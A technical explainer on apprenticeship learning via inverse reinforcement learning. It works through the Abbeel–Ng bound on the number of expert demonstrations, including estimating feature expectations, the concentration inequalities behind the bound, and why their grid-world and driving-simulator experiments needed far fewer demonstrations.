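# How many demonstrations apprenticeship learning needs: estimated feature expectations and guarantees of near-expert performance

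## Feature expectations and how they are estimated from demonstrations

Apprenticeship learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the learner, receives recordings of an expert performing a task and has to find a way of acting that does about as well. The designer supplies no reward, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designer writes down a reward, a number for each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

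Demonstrating a task can be easier than writing down a reward for it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, a mild preference for one lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not believe they could state the weights of these factors with any confidence. Most earlier methods of learning from demonstrations used behaviour cloning, which applies supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each situation. Abbeel and Ng instead compared the learner with the expert through averages of a few chosen features, and proved how many demonstrations suffice for near-expert performance on a reward that the learner never sees.

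### A decision process without a reward

The Markov decision process, the standard model of acting step by step, has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a distribution D over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward R(s) for each state s. Abbeel and Ng remove the reward and write what remains as MDP\R.

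As an example, a car on a two-lane highway is observed at three moments and then always takes an exit. Each state records the car's lane, whether it is close behind another car, and which moment it is. The actions are keeping the lane and changing it, and other traffic makes the next state partly random. Three in four runs start in the right lane.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from a start state produces a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, and the value of a policy is its expected return over start states, traffic and any randomness in the policy. If rewards never exceed 1, no return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This bound is also the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. The highway example uses γ = 0.5 to keep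 the sums short, which gives an effective horizon of 2. Abbeel and Ng used γ = 0.99 in their grid experiments, which gives 100.

### Why the features are enough

The learner does not know the reward, but it does know a list of k features that the reward may depend on. A feature map φ assigns to each state a vector of k numbers between 0 and 1. On the highway there are two features: φ₁ is 1 when the car is in the right lane, φ₂ is 1 when it is tailgating, and both are 0 otherwise, including after the exit. The main assumption is that the true reward is linear in these features:

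R∗(s) = w∗·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Here w∗ is a fixed vector of weights, which the expert may know but no one else does. If the driver's weights are 0.6 for the right lane and −0.4 for tailgating, then tailgating in the right lane earns 0.2. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1.

Requiring the reward to be linear in the features is less restrictive than it looks, because the designer chooses the features. With a separate feature for every pair of state and action, any reward is linear. Designers hope to need far fewer features than that. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had fifteen, five for the car's lane or shoulder and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. Their grid world had 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells but only 64 features, one for each square block of cells.

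The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted sums of the features when the policy runs:

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

This is a vector with k entries, each between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The value of the policy follows from it in one line:

E[Σₜ γᵗ R∗(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w∗·φ(sₜ)] = w∗·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w∗·μ(π)

Only the middle step needs justification. The weights are the same at every moment and in every run, so they can be taken outside both the sum and the expectation.

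If two policies π and π′ have the same feature expectations, their values differ by w·(μ(π) − μ(π′)) = 0 for every w. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore matches the expert's value on every reward linear in the features, including the true one, without having to identify the true reward. Conversely, if two policies have different feature expectations, some linear reward gives them different values. For example, if they differ in the tailgating entry, a reward that puts all its weight on tailgating does this.

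Different behaviour can produce the same feature expectations. A driver who tailgates at the middle moment of half the runs and a driver who tailgates at the last moment of every run both add 0.25 to the tailgating entry. Their tailgating therefore contributes equally to expected reward under any reward built from these two features.

The compression also explains why a few demonstrations may be enough. Ge, in slides also titled *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the number required scales with the number of features and does not depend on the size of the state space or the complexity of the expert's policy.

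### Inverse reinforcement learning and mixed policies

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They considered both an observer who knows the expert's whole policy and one who has only sampled trajectories. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the second case as more common in practice, especially with human experts.

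Abbeel and Ng use this idea in one step of their algorithm. The algorithm computes weights under which the expert beats every policy so far, finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. The performance guarantee requires only that the learned policy's feature expectations be close to the expert's. The weights need not be the true ones, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the expert need not be optimal.

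Often no single policy in the collection gets close, and then a mixed policy can help. A mixed policy draws one of several policies at the start of a run and follows it to the end. If it picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its feature expectations are

λμ(π₁) + (1−λ)μ(π₂)

because a fraction λ of its runs are runs of π₁ and the rest are runs of π₂. On the highway, let one policy stay in the right lane or move there at once, with feature expectations (1.5, 0.7). Let another be in the left lane at the middle moment, to overtake, and back on the right at the last, with (1.0, 0.3). A fair coin tossed before each run gives (1.25, 0.5). Tossing the coin anew at every step would be a different policy. It would produce sequences of states that neither driver produces, and its feature expectations need not be the average of theirs.

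Mixing policies lets the learner reach any weighted average of the vectors it has found, that is, any point in their convex hull. It reaches that point only on average over runs, because each run follows a single policy.

### Averaging over demonstrations

For its own policies the learner can obtain μ(π) by computation. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) lists simulation, value iteration (a standard method for solving decision processes) and linear programming as ways to do it. The expert's policy is not available for any of this. All the learner has is m recorded trajectories, so it replaces the expectation by an average, the Monte Carlo estimate:

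μ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

The index i runs over the trajectories, and μ_E without the hat is the expert's true feature expectations. Suppose there are three recorded drives. With γ = 0.5, the three moments in each drive have weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

| Drive | In right lane | Tailgating | Discounted sum, right lane | Discounted sum, tailgating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
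| B | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Average | | | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The estimate is μ̂_E = (1.25, 0.5), which happens to equal the feature expectations of the fair-coin mixture. Under the weights (0.6, −0.4), its value is 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55, the same as the average of the three drives' returns, 0.95, 0.35 and 0.35. The learner could not average the returns itself, because calculating them requires the weights.

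No one can record an infinite run, so Abbeel and Ng cut each trajectory after H steps. The missing part of each feature's sum is at most γᴴ/(1−γ), so H = log_γ(ε(1−γ)) steps keep this error to at most ε. With γ = 0.99, each sum can be as large as 100, and keeping the error to 0.1 takes 688 steps. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) also finds that the required run length scales with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), up to logarithmic factors.

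Cutting runs short biases the estimate slightly downwards. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) mentions an unbiased alternative from Kakade and Langford (2002), which stops each run at random. If the run ends with probability 1−γ after each state, it ends at step t with probability (1−γ)γᵗ, so the features of the final state, divided by 1−γ, have exactly μ_E as their expectation. However, the learner uses only one state from each run.

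### Turning an error in features into an error in value

The estimate will be somewhat wrong, and the learner will match it only approximately. What matters is how much value a mismatch v = μ − μ′ can cost, that is, how large w·v can be when w is unknown. The answer depends on how one measures the size of a vector. Three norms are in common use:

- the 1-norm ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries;
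- the 2-norm ‖v‖₂, the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares;
- the maximum norm ‖v‖∞, the largest absolute value of any entry.

Suppose a learner on the highway ends up with (0.95, 0.9) where the expert has (1.25, 0.5). The mismatch is (0.3, −0.4), with a 1-norm of 0.7, a 2-norm of 0.5 and a maximum norm of 0.4. Two inequalities bound the damage:

|w·v| ≤ ‖w‖₁ ‖v‖∞  and  |w·v| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖v‖₂

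The bound with the maximum norm holds because no entry of v exceeds ‖v‖∞, so the weighted sum cannot exceed ‖v‖∞ times the total weight. The bound with two 2-norms is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If we know only that ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, the maximum norm bounds the value gap (the expert's value minus the learner's) by 0.4. Cauchy–Schwarz gives a looser bound of 0.5, since ‖w‖₂ never exceeds ‖w‖₁. For the driver's actual weights, the gap is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34.

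The choice of norm hardly matters with two features, but it does with many, because the 2-norm can be as large as √k times the maximum norm. For example, a hundred entries each off by 0.01 have a maximum norm of 0.01 and a 2-norm of 0.1. Abbeel and Ng assume ‖w∗‖₁ ≤ 1 but argue through the 2-norm. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* limits only the 2-norm of the weights, a weaker assumption under which small errors in every feature can add up to the 2-norm of the error.

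### How far an average can stray

Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, bounds the probability that an average of independent, bounded quantities lands far from its expectation. Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, gives the general form for sums whose terms each have their own range. For m independent quantities between 0 and 1 with a common expectation, the chance that their average X̄ misses that expectation by τ or more is

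P(|X̄ − E[X̄]| ≥ τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mτ²)

Discounted feature sums lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so multiplying them by 1−γ rescales them to between 0 and 1. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) notes that the same upper bound of 1/(1−γ) holds for the Monte Carlo estimate, whichever trajectories the expert produces.

Try the inequality on the right-lane feature with τ = 0.1. For the three drives in the table the right-hand side is 2 exp(−0.06), about 1.88. A probability is never above 1 anyway, so three drives establish nothing at this precision. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, solves the formula for the sample size. To keep the failure probability at or below δ it suffices to have

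m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2τ²)

which for δ = 0.05 means 185 drives. Tightening δ tenfold, to 0.005, raises this only to 300, whereas halving τ raises it to 738. Confidence is cheap and precision is expensive.

Seldin points out that the proof fails without independence, at the step that turns the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. States within one drive depend heavily on each other, so m is the number of trajectories, not of recorded moments. The trajectories must be drawn independently from the same start distribution and the same policy. This condition fails if the expert tires during the session or drives every run behind the same slow lorry.

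Hoeffding's inequality covers one feature at a time, and the learner needs all k estimates to be good at once. The union bound handles that: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities,

P(A₁ or … or A_k) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(A_k)

If each of the two highway features is allowed a failure probability of 0.025, each needs ln(80)/0.02 drives, which rounds up to 220. The same 220 recordings serve both features. With probability at least 0.95, both estimates are off by less than 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. For the 64 features of the grid world, the same calculation gives 393 demonstrations. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) also applies Hoeffding's inequality to each feature and then a union bound to control the maximum norm of the error. Its sample size is four times as large for the same precision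 because its version of the inequality allows quantities with a range of length 2.

The union bound holds even when the features are dependent, as lane and tailgating plainly are. It can be loose because it ignores that dependence. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, points out that two nearly identical prediction rules have nearly identical errors, yet the union bound counts each rule's failure probability in full. It would do the same for two nearly identical features.

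Sutherland also explains that a result that holds "with probability at least 1−δ" holds with that probability over the draw of the sample, here the m demonstrations. Traffic might happen to be sparse on all 220 recorded drives, for instance, and δ is an upper bound on the chance of getting a sample so unrepresentative that some feature's estimate is off by τ or more. If many teams each recorded 220 drives of the same expert, at most about one team in twenty should expect such an error. Once a team has made its recordings, each estimate is either within the tolerance or outside it, and the team cannot tell which from the bound. The chance that the learned driver crashes on its next trip is separate from δ. It depends on the policy and the traffic, and it can be large even when every estimate is accurate, if the expert crashes often too.

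## The 2004 bound on the number of demonstrations

After estimating the expert's feature expectations, the learner has to find a policy whose own feature expectations come close to that estimate. Abbeel and Ng search for one by alternating between guessing a reward and planning for that reward. Their bound on the number of demonstrations has to account for both the error in the estimate and the mismatch that remains after the search.

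### The search for a matching policy

In the max-margin version of the algorithm, the learner does the following:

1. Pick any policy π⁽⁰⁾ and compute its feature expectations μ⁽⁰⁾.
2. Find the weights w, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The margin is t = max_w min_j w·(μ̂_E − μ⁽ʲ⁾).
3. If t is at most a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

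The margin t is the distance from μ̂_E to the nearest point in the convex hull of the vectors found so far, and w points from that point towards μ̂_E. A support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two groups of points, solves the same problem if one group is the expert's point and the other is the policies' points. Any solver for quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints, can also solve it.

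The projection version needs no such solver. It keeps a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture of policies, and uses the weights w = μ̂_E − μ̄. When the planner returns a new policy with feature expectations μ′, the algorithm moves μ̄ along the straight line towards μ′ and stops at the point nearest to μ̂_E:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ′ − μ̄),  where α = (μ′ − μ̄)·(μ̂_E − μ̄) / ‖μ′ − μ̄‖₂²

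The margin t is now the distance that remains between μ̄ and μ̂_E.

In the highway example, the learner starts from the policy that keeps to the right lane, with feature expectations (1.5, 0.7), and the target is (1.25, 0.5). The guessed reward has weights (−0.25, −0.2) because the starting policy has too much of both features. If the best policy for this reward is the one that overtakes at the middle moment, with (1.0, 0.3), then α = 0.205/0.41 = 0.5. The new mixture, which chooses between the two policies by a fair coin toss, equals the target, so the search stops. It has matched the driver's feature expectations without recovering the driver's reward, since the guessed reward penalises the right lane and the driver's true weight for it is +0.6.

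*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* shows that the projection version is, with a slight modification, a method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here the function is half the squared distance to μ̂_E, and the set contains all feature expectations that mixed policies can attain. The corners of the set are feature expectations of deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. The grid world has four actions and 16,384 cells, so it has 4¹⁶³⁸⁴ deterministic policies, a number with nearly ten thousand digits, which is far too many to list the corners and compute the nearest point directly. Each step of the Frank–Wolfe method only requires finding the corner that lies furthest in a given direction, which is an ordinary planning problem.

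### Choosing one policy from the collection

The max-margin algorithm returns every policy it has found. Once the margin is at most ε, each weight vector w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 has at least one policy in the collection that satisfies

w·μ⁽ⁱ⁾ ≥ w·μ̂_E − ε

The true weights w∗ are one such vector, so if the estimate were exact, some policy in the collection would be at most ε worse than the expert. Which policy this is depends on the unknown w∗.

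One of the two solutions Abbeel and Ng offer is for the designer to inspect the policies and pick one that performs acceptably, as they did in their driving simulation. The designer needs to inspect at most k + 1 policies, or 65 in the grid world, because, by Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set of k-dimensional vectors is a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those vectors. The chosen policy can even outperform the expert. Under the driver's weights, keeping right is worth 0.62, overtaking 0.48 and the expert's driving 0.55, so a designer who shares the driver's preferences would choose to keep right.

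If no person chooses a policy from the collection, the learner solves one more quadratic program to find the probabilities λᵢ that bring Σᵢ λᵢμ⁽ⁱ⁾ as close as possible to μ̂_E. It then uses the mixed policy with those probabilities. Unlike a single policy from the collection, the mixture performs close to the expert under all weights at once. The projection version can skip this program by updating the probabilities along with μ̄ at every step, as *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* does.

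Some designers may not want a car that chooses at random, at the start of each trip, which of several policies to follow. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) showed how to convert any such mixed policy into a single policy with the same feature expectations. In each state, the new policy chooses each action in the same proportion as the mixture does there, with each visit weighted by its discount. This differs from redrawing one of the original policies at every step with the mixture's probabilities, because a policy that rarely visits a state has little influence on the actions chosen there.

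### The number of iterations

Theorem 1 of Abbeel and Ng covers both versions. The search reaches a margin of at most ε after at most

n = O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1−γ)ε) ) )

iterations, where O(…) leaves out a constant factor. A little geometry explains why. Let d be the current distance from μ̄ to μ̂_E, and assume that some policy, possibly a mixed one, attains μ̂_E. The planner's new policy is the best one in the direction from μ̄ to μ̂_E, so its vector μ′ reaches at least a distance d in that direction. Sideways, μ′ can be off by at most D, the largest distance between two attainable vectors. The line from μ̄ to μ′ therefore makes an angle with the direction of the target whose tangent is at most D/d. The point on this line nearest to μ̂_E is then at a distance of at most

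d · D/√(D² + d²)

As long as d exceeds ε, each iteration multiplies the distance by at most D/√(D² + ε²). The distance starts at D or less, so taking logarithms gives Theorem 1 if D is at most √k/(1−γ).

The short paper is inconsistent about the value of D. Its Lemma 3, which bounds the progress of one iteration, has the factor k/√(k² + (1−γ)²d²), which implies D = k/(1−γ), but the proof of Theorem 1 uses √k, which implies D = √k/(1−γ). The tighter value is correct. Each of the k entries of a feature vector lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so two vectors differ by at most 1/(1−γ) in each entry, and the distance between them is at most √k/(1−γ). *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* uses the same diameter. Lemma 3 as printed is true but looser than necessary, and Theorem 1 still holds.

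The difference between √k and k would matter if one used the lemma to choose the number of iterations. For 64 features and a tolerance of 5% of the largest possible return, the proof gives about 260,000 iterations with √k and about 16.6 million with k. Both are far more than the 30 iterations Abbeel and Ng ran in their driving simulation.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* removes the logarithm from the bound on iterations by applying the known analysis of the Frank–Wolfe method. It also adds steps that reduce the weight of early policies in the mixture that no longer help. With these steps, the error falls exponentially with the number of iterations, at a rate that depends on the shape of the attainable set. These improvements reduce computing time but do not change the number of demonstrations needed.

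### The number of demonstrations

Theorem 2 is the bound itself. Suppose the learner estimates the expert's feature expectations from

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

trajectories. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, the search ends within the number of iterations in Theorem 1 and produces a policy π̃ whose value is at most ε below the expert's, for any true reward w∗·φ(s) with ‖w∗‖₁ ≤ 1. The proof takes seven steps:

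1. For a single feature i, multiplying the discounted sums by 1−γ puts them between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives P((1−γ)|μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ| > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mτ²).
2. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the k features misses by more than τ is at most 2k exp(−2mτ²).
3. Set τ = ε(1−γ)/(2√k). The exponent becomes −m(ε(1−γ))²/(2k), and the whole expression is at most δ exactly when m satisfies the bound. With probability at least 1−δ, then, ‖μ̂_E − μ_E‖∞ ≤ ε/(2√k).
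4. The 2-norm of a vector with k entries is at most √k times its maximum norm, so ‖μ̂_E − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε/2.
5. Run the search with tolerance ε/2. By Theorem 1 it ends with ‖μ(π̃) − μ̂_E‖₂ ≤ ε/2.
6. By the triangle inequality the two halves add up to ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.
7. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w∗·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w∗‖₂ · ε ≤ ε, because ‖w∗‖₂ ≤ ‖w∗‖₁ ≤ 1.

Only the first three steps are probabilistic. If the estimate is good, the remaining steps hold with certainty for all admissible weights at once. The guarantee therefore covers infinitely many possible rewards without requiring extra demonstrations.

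Each part of the formula has its own origin:

| Part of the bound | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1/ε² | the square of τ in Hoeffding's inequality |
| 1/(1−γ)² | the range of the discounted sums |
| 2 in front | 1/2 from Hoeffding's exponent, times 4 from halving ε |
| k in front | the step from the maximum norm to the 2-norm |
| 2 inside the logarithm | errors in either direction |
| k inside the logarithm | the union bound over features |
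| 1/δ inside the logarithm | the permitted failure probability |

The number of features, k, appears twice in the bound. The union bound contributes only a logarithmic factor. The change of norm adds a full factor of k, because it covers the case where all features are off by the maximum amount at once. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the maximum norm alone gives a tighter bound when the absolute weights add up to 1. Analyses from 2007 on use this to drop the factor of k.

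The even split of ε between estimation and search is also a choice. If estimation gets nine tenths of ε and the search one tenth, the required number of demonstrations falls to 31% of the original. The search must then come five times as close to its target, which takes about 25 times as many iterations. This is a good trade when an expert's time costs more than a computer's.

The number of states does not appear in the formula. Each trajectory enters the proof only as k numbers in a fixed range, and Hoeffding's inequality needs only that range, so it doesn't matter how many routes through the state space could have produced those numbers. A larger state space does make planning harder, but that requires more computation, not more demonstrations. The number of states can still affect the bound if the number of features, k, grows with it. If a designer gave each of the grid's 16,384 cells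 its own feature, the bound would be about 44 million demonstrations for an error of 10% of the largest return, at δ = 0.05.

### The bound in numbers

Take the grid world's 64 features, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. A normalised error of 0.1 means ε = 10, since returns can be as large as 100. The bound gives

m ≥ (2 × 64/0.1²) × ln(128/0.05) = 12,800 × 7.848,

which rounds up to 100,452 trajectories. By comparison, 393 demonstrations are enough to bring all 64 estimates within 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. Halving ε multiplies that requirement by 4 and the change of norm multiplies it by 64. Together these two steps account for the whole difference.

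| Change to the example | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| None | 100,452 |
| δ = 0.005 instead of 0.05 | 129,925 |
| 128 features instead of 64 | 218,648 |
| Normalised error 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 401,806 |

The number of demonstrations the bound requires does not depend on the discount factor γ if the normalised error is fixed, but it depends strongly on γ if the error ε is fixed in units of return. Confusing the two can make the bound look much worse. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) lists 1,624,056 demonstrations for the 2004 bound at a threshold of 0.1 and calls such bounds highly impractical. The formula gives exactly this figure for four features, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 in units of return. Returns can then be as large as 20, so the error is only 0.5% of the maximum. With an error of 10%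 of the maximum, the formula gives 4,061. Trinh and colleagues define the threshold for their own method as a fraction of the difference in value between the best policy and a random one, so a like-for-like figure would depend on that difference in each of their gridworlds. Thousands of demonstrations are still too many for most human teachers, and Brown and Niekum also judge bounds of this kind too loose for practical use.

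### The error from cutting trajectories short

The proof assumes infinite trajectories, but the recordings are finite. If the designer also allows an error of 10 from truncating the recordings, the formula for recording length gives log₀.₉₉(0.1) = 229.1, so each recording needs 230 steps.

After 230 steps, a feature that stays active forever would still contribute 0.99²³⁰/0.01 = 9.91 to its sum. Cutting the sum off there can therefore introduce an error almost as large as ε, which Theorem 2 does not account for. Because the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the missing part changes the expert's value by at most 9.91. The guaranteed value gap grows from 10 to about 19.9, or from 10% to about 20% of the largest return. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, by Syed and Schapire, therefore adds the truncation error to the bound as a separate term.

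One way to keep the total error at 10 is to allow 1 for cutting the demonstrations short and 9 for everything else. This requires 124,015 demonstrations of 459 steps each.

Even with the shorter recordings, the demonstrations the bound requires contain 23 million states in total, around 1,400 for every cell of the grid. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, which is a great advantage in a very large state space, but this grid is small enough that the demonstrations could cover all of it many times over.

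### Estimates that no policy attains

The geometric argument for Theorem 1 assumed that some policy attains μ̂_E. But μ̂_E is an average over a finite sample, so there may be no policy that attains it. The short paper by Abbeel and Ng proves only the case where such a policy exists, and a footnote refers to a longer version for the other case.

This happens easily on the highway. Three in four runs start in the right lane, so the highest right-lane entry any policy can have is 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.5, which a driver reaches by always keeping right or moving there at once. If all three of this driver's recorded runs start in the right lane, which has a probability of 27/64, or 42%, the estimate is 1.75. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* notes that an expert who is optimal for some reward sits on the boundary of the attainable set, where a small sampling error can push the estimate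 outside. Cutting the runs short has a similar effect in the grid world. Every cell belongs to exactly one block, so the 64 entries of any policy's feature expectations add up to 100. After 230 steps they add up to only 90.1, so no policy can attain the truncated estimate.

If the target is unattainable, the distance cannot fall to zero and the stopping test may never succeed. The step size α can also exceed 1, which would give some policies in the mixture a negative probability. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* therefore restricts α to the range from 0 to 1. In the longer version of their paper, Abbeel and Ng prove that the search converges to a small ball around μ̂_E that touches the attainable set.

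The Frank–Wolfe analysis provides another way to complete the proof, with the same number of demonstrations. Leave truncation aside for the moment. With probability at least 1−δ, the estimate lies within ε/2 of μ_E, which is attainable because the expert attains it. Let q be the attainable point nearest to μ̂_E. Moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them, and μ_E is already in the set, so q also lies within ε/2 of μ_E. After T iterations, the squared distance from the learner's mixture to q is at most 4D²/(T+1), with D = √k/(1−γ) as before. It follows that

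T = 16k/((1−γ)²ε²)

iterations bring the mixture within ε/2 of q and within ε of μ_E. In the example this is 102,400 iterations. The learner should run for this fixed number and not wait for the margin to reach ε/2.

The same argument covers truncation, which also shifts the target. In the grid world, the missing entries add up to 9.91, so their 2-norm is at most 9.91, and the total of 19.9 holds even though no policy can attain the truncated estimate.

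### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee rests on several conditions, and the recordings themselves cannot confirm most of them:

- The expert follows one fixed policy, and the trajectories are independent runs of it from the start distribution D. The learner's value refers to the same distribution.
- The expert acts in the same decision process as the learner. If the human driver can see a car that the learner's state does not include, μ_E itself may be unattainable, and no number of demonstrations will change that.
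- The learner knows the transition probabilities or has a simulator. Abbeel and Ng do not use the demonstrations to learn how the environment behaves. With only a simulator, the learner has to estimate its own feature expectations from simulated runs. The sampling version in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* needs a number of these that grows with the square of the iteration number, but they take none of the expert's time.
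- A planner finds the best policy for any weights. If it finds one that is merely close to the best, its shortfall adds to the value gap, as Syed and Schapire set out.
- The designer knows the features, and the true reward is linear in them with ‖w∗‖₁ ≤ 1. Any representation error adds to the gap.

The expert does not have to be optimal. Abbeel and Ng suppose that the expert is trying to maximise the reward, without necessarily succeeding, but the proof requires only that μ_E comes from a policy that someone followed. For the same reason, the theorem compares the learner with the expert, not with the best possible policy. Syed and Schapire point out that a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations performs close to the expert's level, even when that level is poor.

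## Why experiments need fewer demonstrations than the bound

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in a grid world and a driving simulator, and in both it worked with far fewer demonstrations than their theorem requires. This is partly because of how they scored the learner and partly because the theorem covers worst cases that these tasks exclude.

### The grid world

In the grid world with 64 regions, each move has a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one. Abbeel and Ng gave each region a 10% chance of a random positive reward, scaled the rewards to add up to 1 and discarded grids with fewer than two rewarded regions. A typical grid therefore has six or seven rewarded regions. Each run starts in a random cell, and the expert follows the optimal policy.

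They varied the number of recorded trajectories from 1 to 100,000 and compared five learners, averaging over 20 random grids:

- apprenticeship learning with all 64 features;
- apprenticeship learning with only the features of the rewarded regions;
- a learner that copies the expert's action in any cell where it has seen the expert, and acts at random elsewhere;
- a learner that chooses actions in each region with the frequencies the expert showed there;
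- a learner that always takes the expert's most frequent action in the region.

Both versions of apprenticeship learning came close to the expert after only a few trajectories, and the version that was given the regions with rewards needed fewer. The two learners that copy the expert region by region beat the cell-by-cell copier at first but never reached the expert's level, because a single rule for a whole region is too crude. The cell-by-cell copier has too little data, since a trajectory of 230 steps visits at most 1.4% of the cells and this learner moves at random everywhere else.

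To compare these results with the theorem, solve its formula for the error that m trajectories permit:

ε(1−γ) = √(2k ln(2k/δ)/m)

With 64 features and δ = 0.05, the bound on normalised error stays above 1 until the number of trajectories, m, reaches 1,005. No value gap can exceed 1 on this scale, so the theorem guarantees nothing with fewer trajectories. At 100,000 trajectories, the most that Abbeel and Ng tried, the bound is 0.1, which is still weak in this grid world. If six regions share the reward equally, no step earns more than 1/6, so an error of 0.1 is at least 60% of the expert's return.

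The experiment also used a more lenient measure of success than the theorem. Abbeel and Ng scored the best policy in the collection that the algorithm returned, which they could identify because they knew the true reward. A learner without the reward would have to use the mixed policy, whose value is a weighted average of the values in the collection and so can't exceed the best of them. Abbeel and Ng do not report the mixed policy's score.

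### The driving simulator

In the simulator, the car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision. Its five actions steer it into one of three lanes or off the road on either side. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the simulator recorded 1,200 states per drive.

The table gives the percentage of time in each condition, first for the human and then for the learned policy that Abbeel and Ng picked by inspection. Neither spent appreciable time off the road on the left.

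| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right | 0 / 0 | 13 / 9 | 20 / 23 | 60 / 60 | 7 / 8 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 12 / 13 | 6 / 10 | 47 / 32 | 47 / 58 | 0 / 0 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 71 / 74 | 29 / 26 |
| Off road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 29 / 27 | 71 / 73 |
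| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the algorithm reproduced every style qualitatively. They could not measure the value gap because no one had specified a reward. The largest mismatch among these features is in the nasty style, where the learned car spent 15 percentage points less time in the middle lane. If the reward depended only on time in the middle lane, that would be a normalised gap of 0.15. But the nasty style aimed to hit cars, and the learned car hit them slightly more often than the human did.

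For one trajectory, 15 features and δ = 0.05, the theorem bounds the normalised error at √(30 × ln 600), or about 13.9. That is nearly fourteen times the largest possible gap, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this experiment. Bringing the bound below 1 would take 192 drives, or more than six hours of driving.

The driving results do not contradict the theorem, because they hardly test the error it covers, which is the difference between the recorded demonstration and the driver's long-run behaviour. The table compares the learned policy with the same two-minute recording that served as its target, so a close match shows only that the search worked. Measuring the error would need a second drive in the same style.

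A two-minute recording may still be quite representative, because the car covers three kilometres and keeps meeting new traffic. The human's figures in the original table correspond to whole numbers of the 1,200 recorded states, which suggests that Abbeel and Ng used plain time averages here. Discounted sums would have made much less use of the recording, because with γ = 0.99 the first ten seconds would carry 63% of the weight. In the theorem, each trajectory counts as a single draw, however much variety it contains.

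### Features that cannot all vary at once

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Hoeffding's inequality as calibrated to the worst-case distribution over a quantity's range. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the worst case is that it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which gives a variance of 1/4. In the grid world, the expert would have to stay in one region throughout half of all runs and never enter it in the other half.

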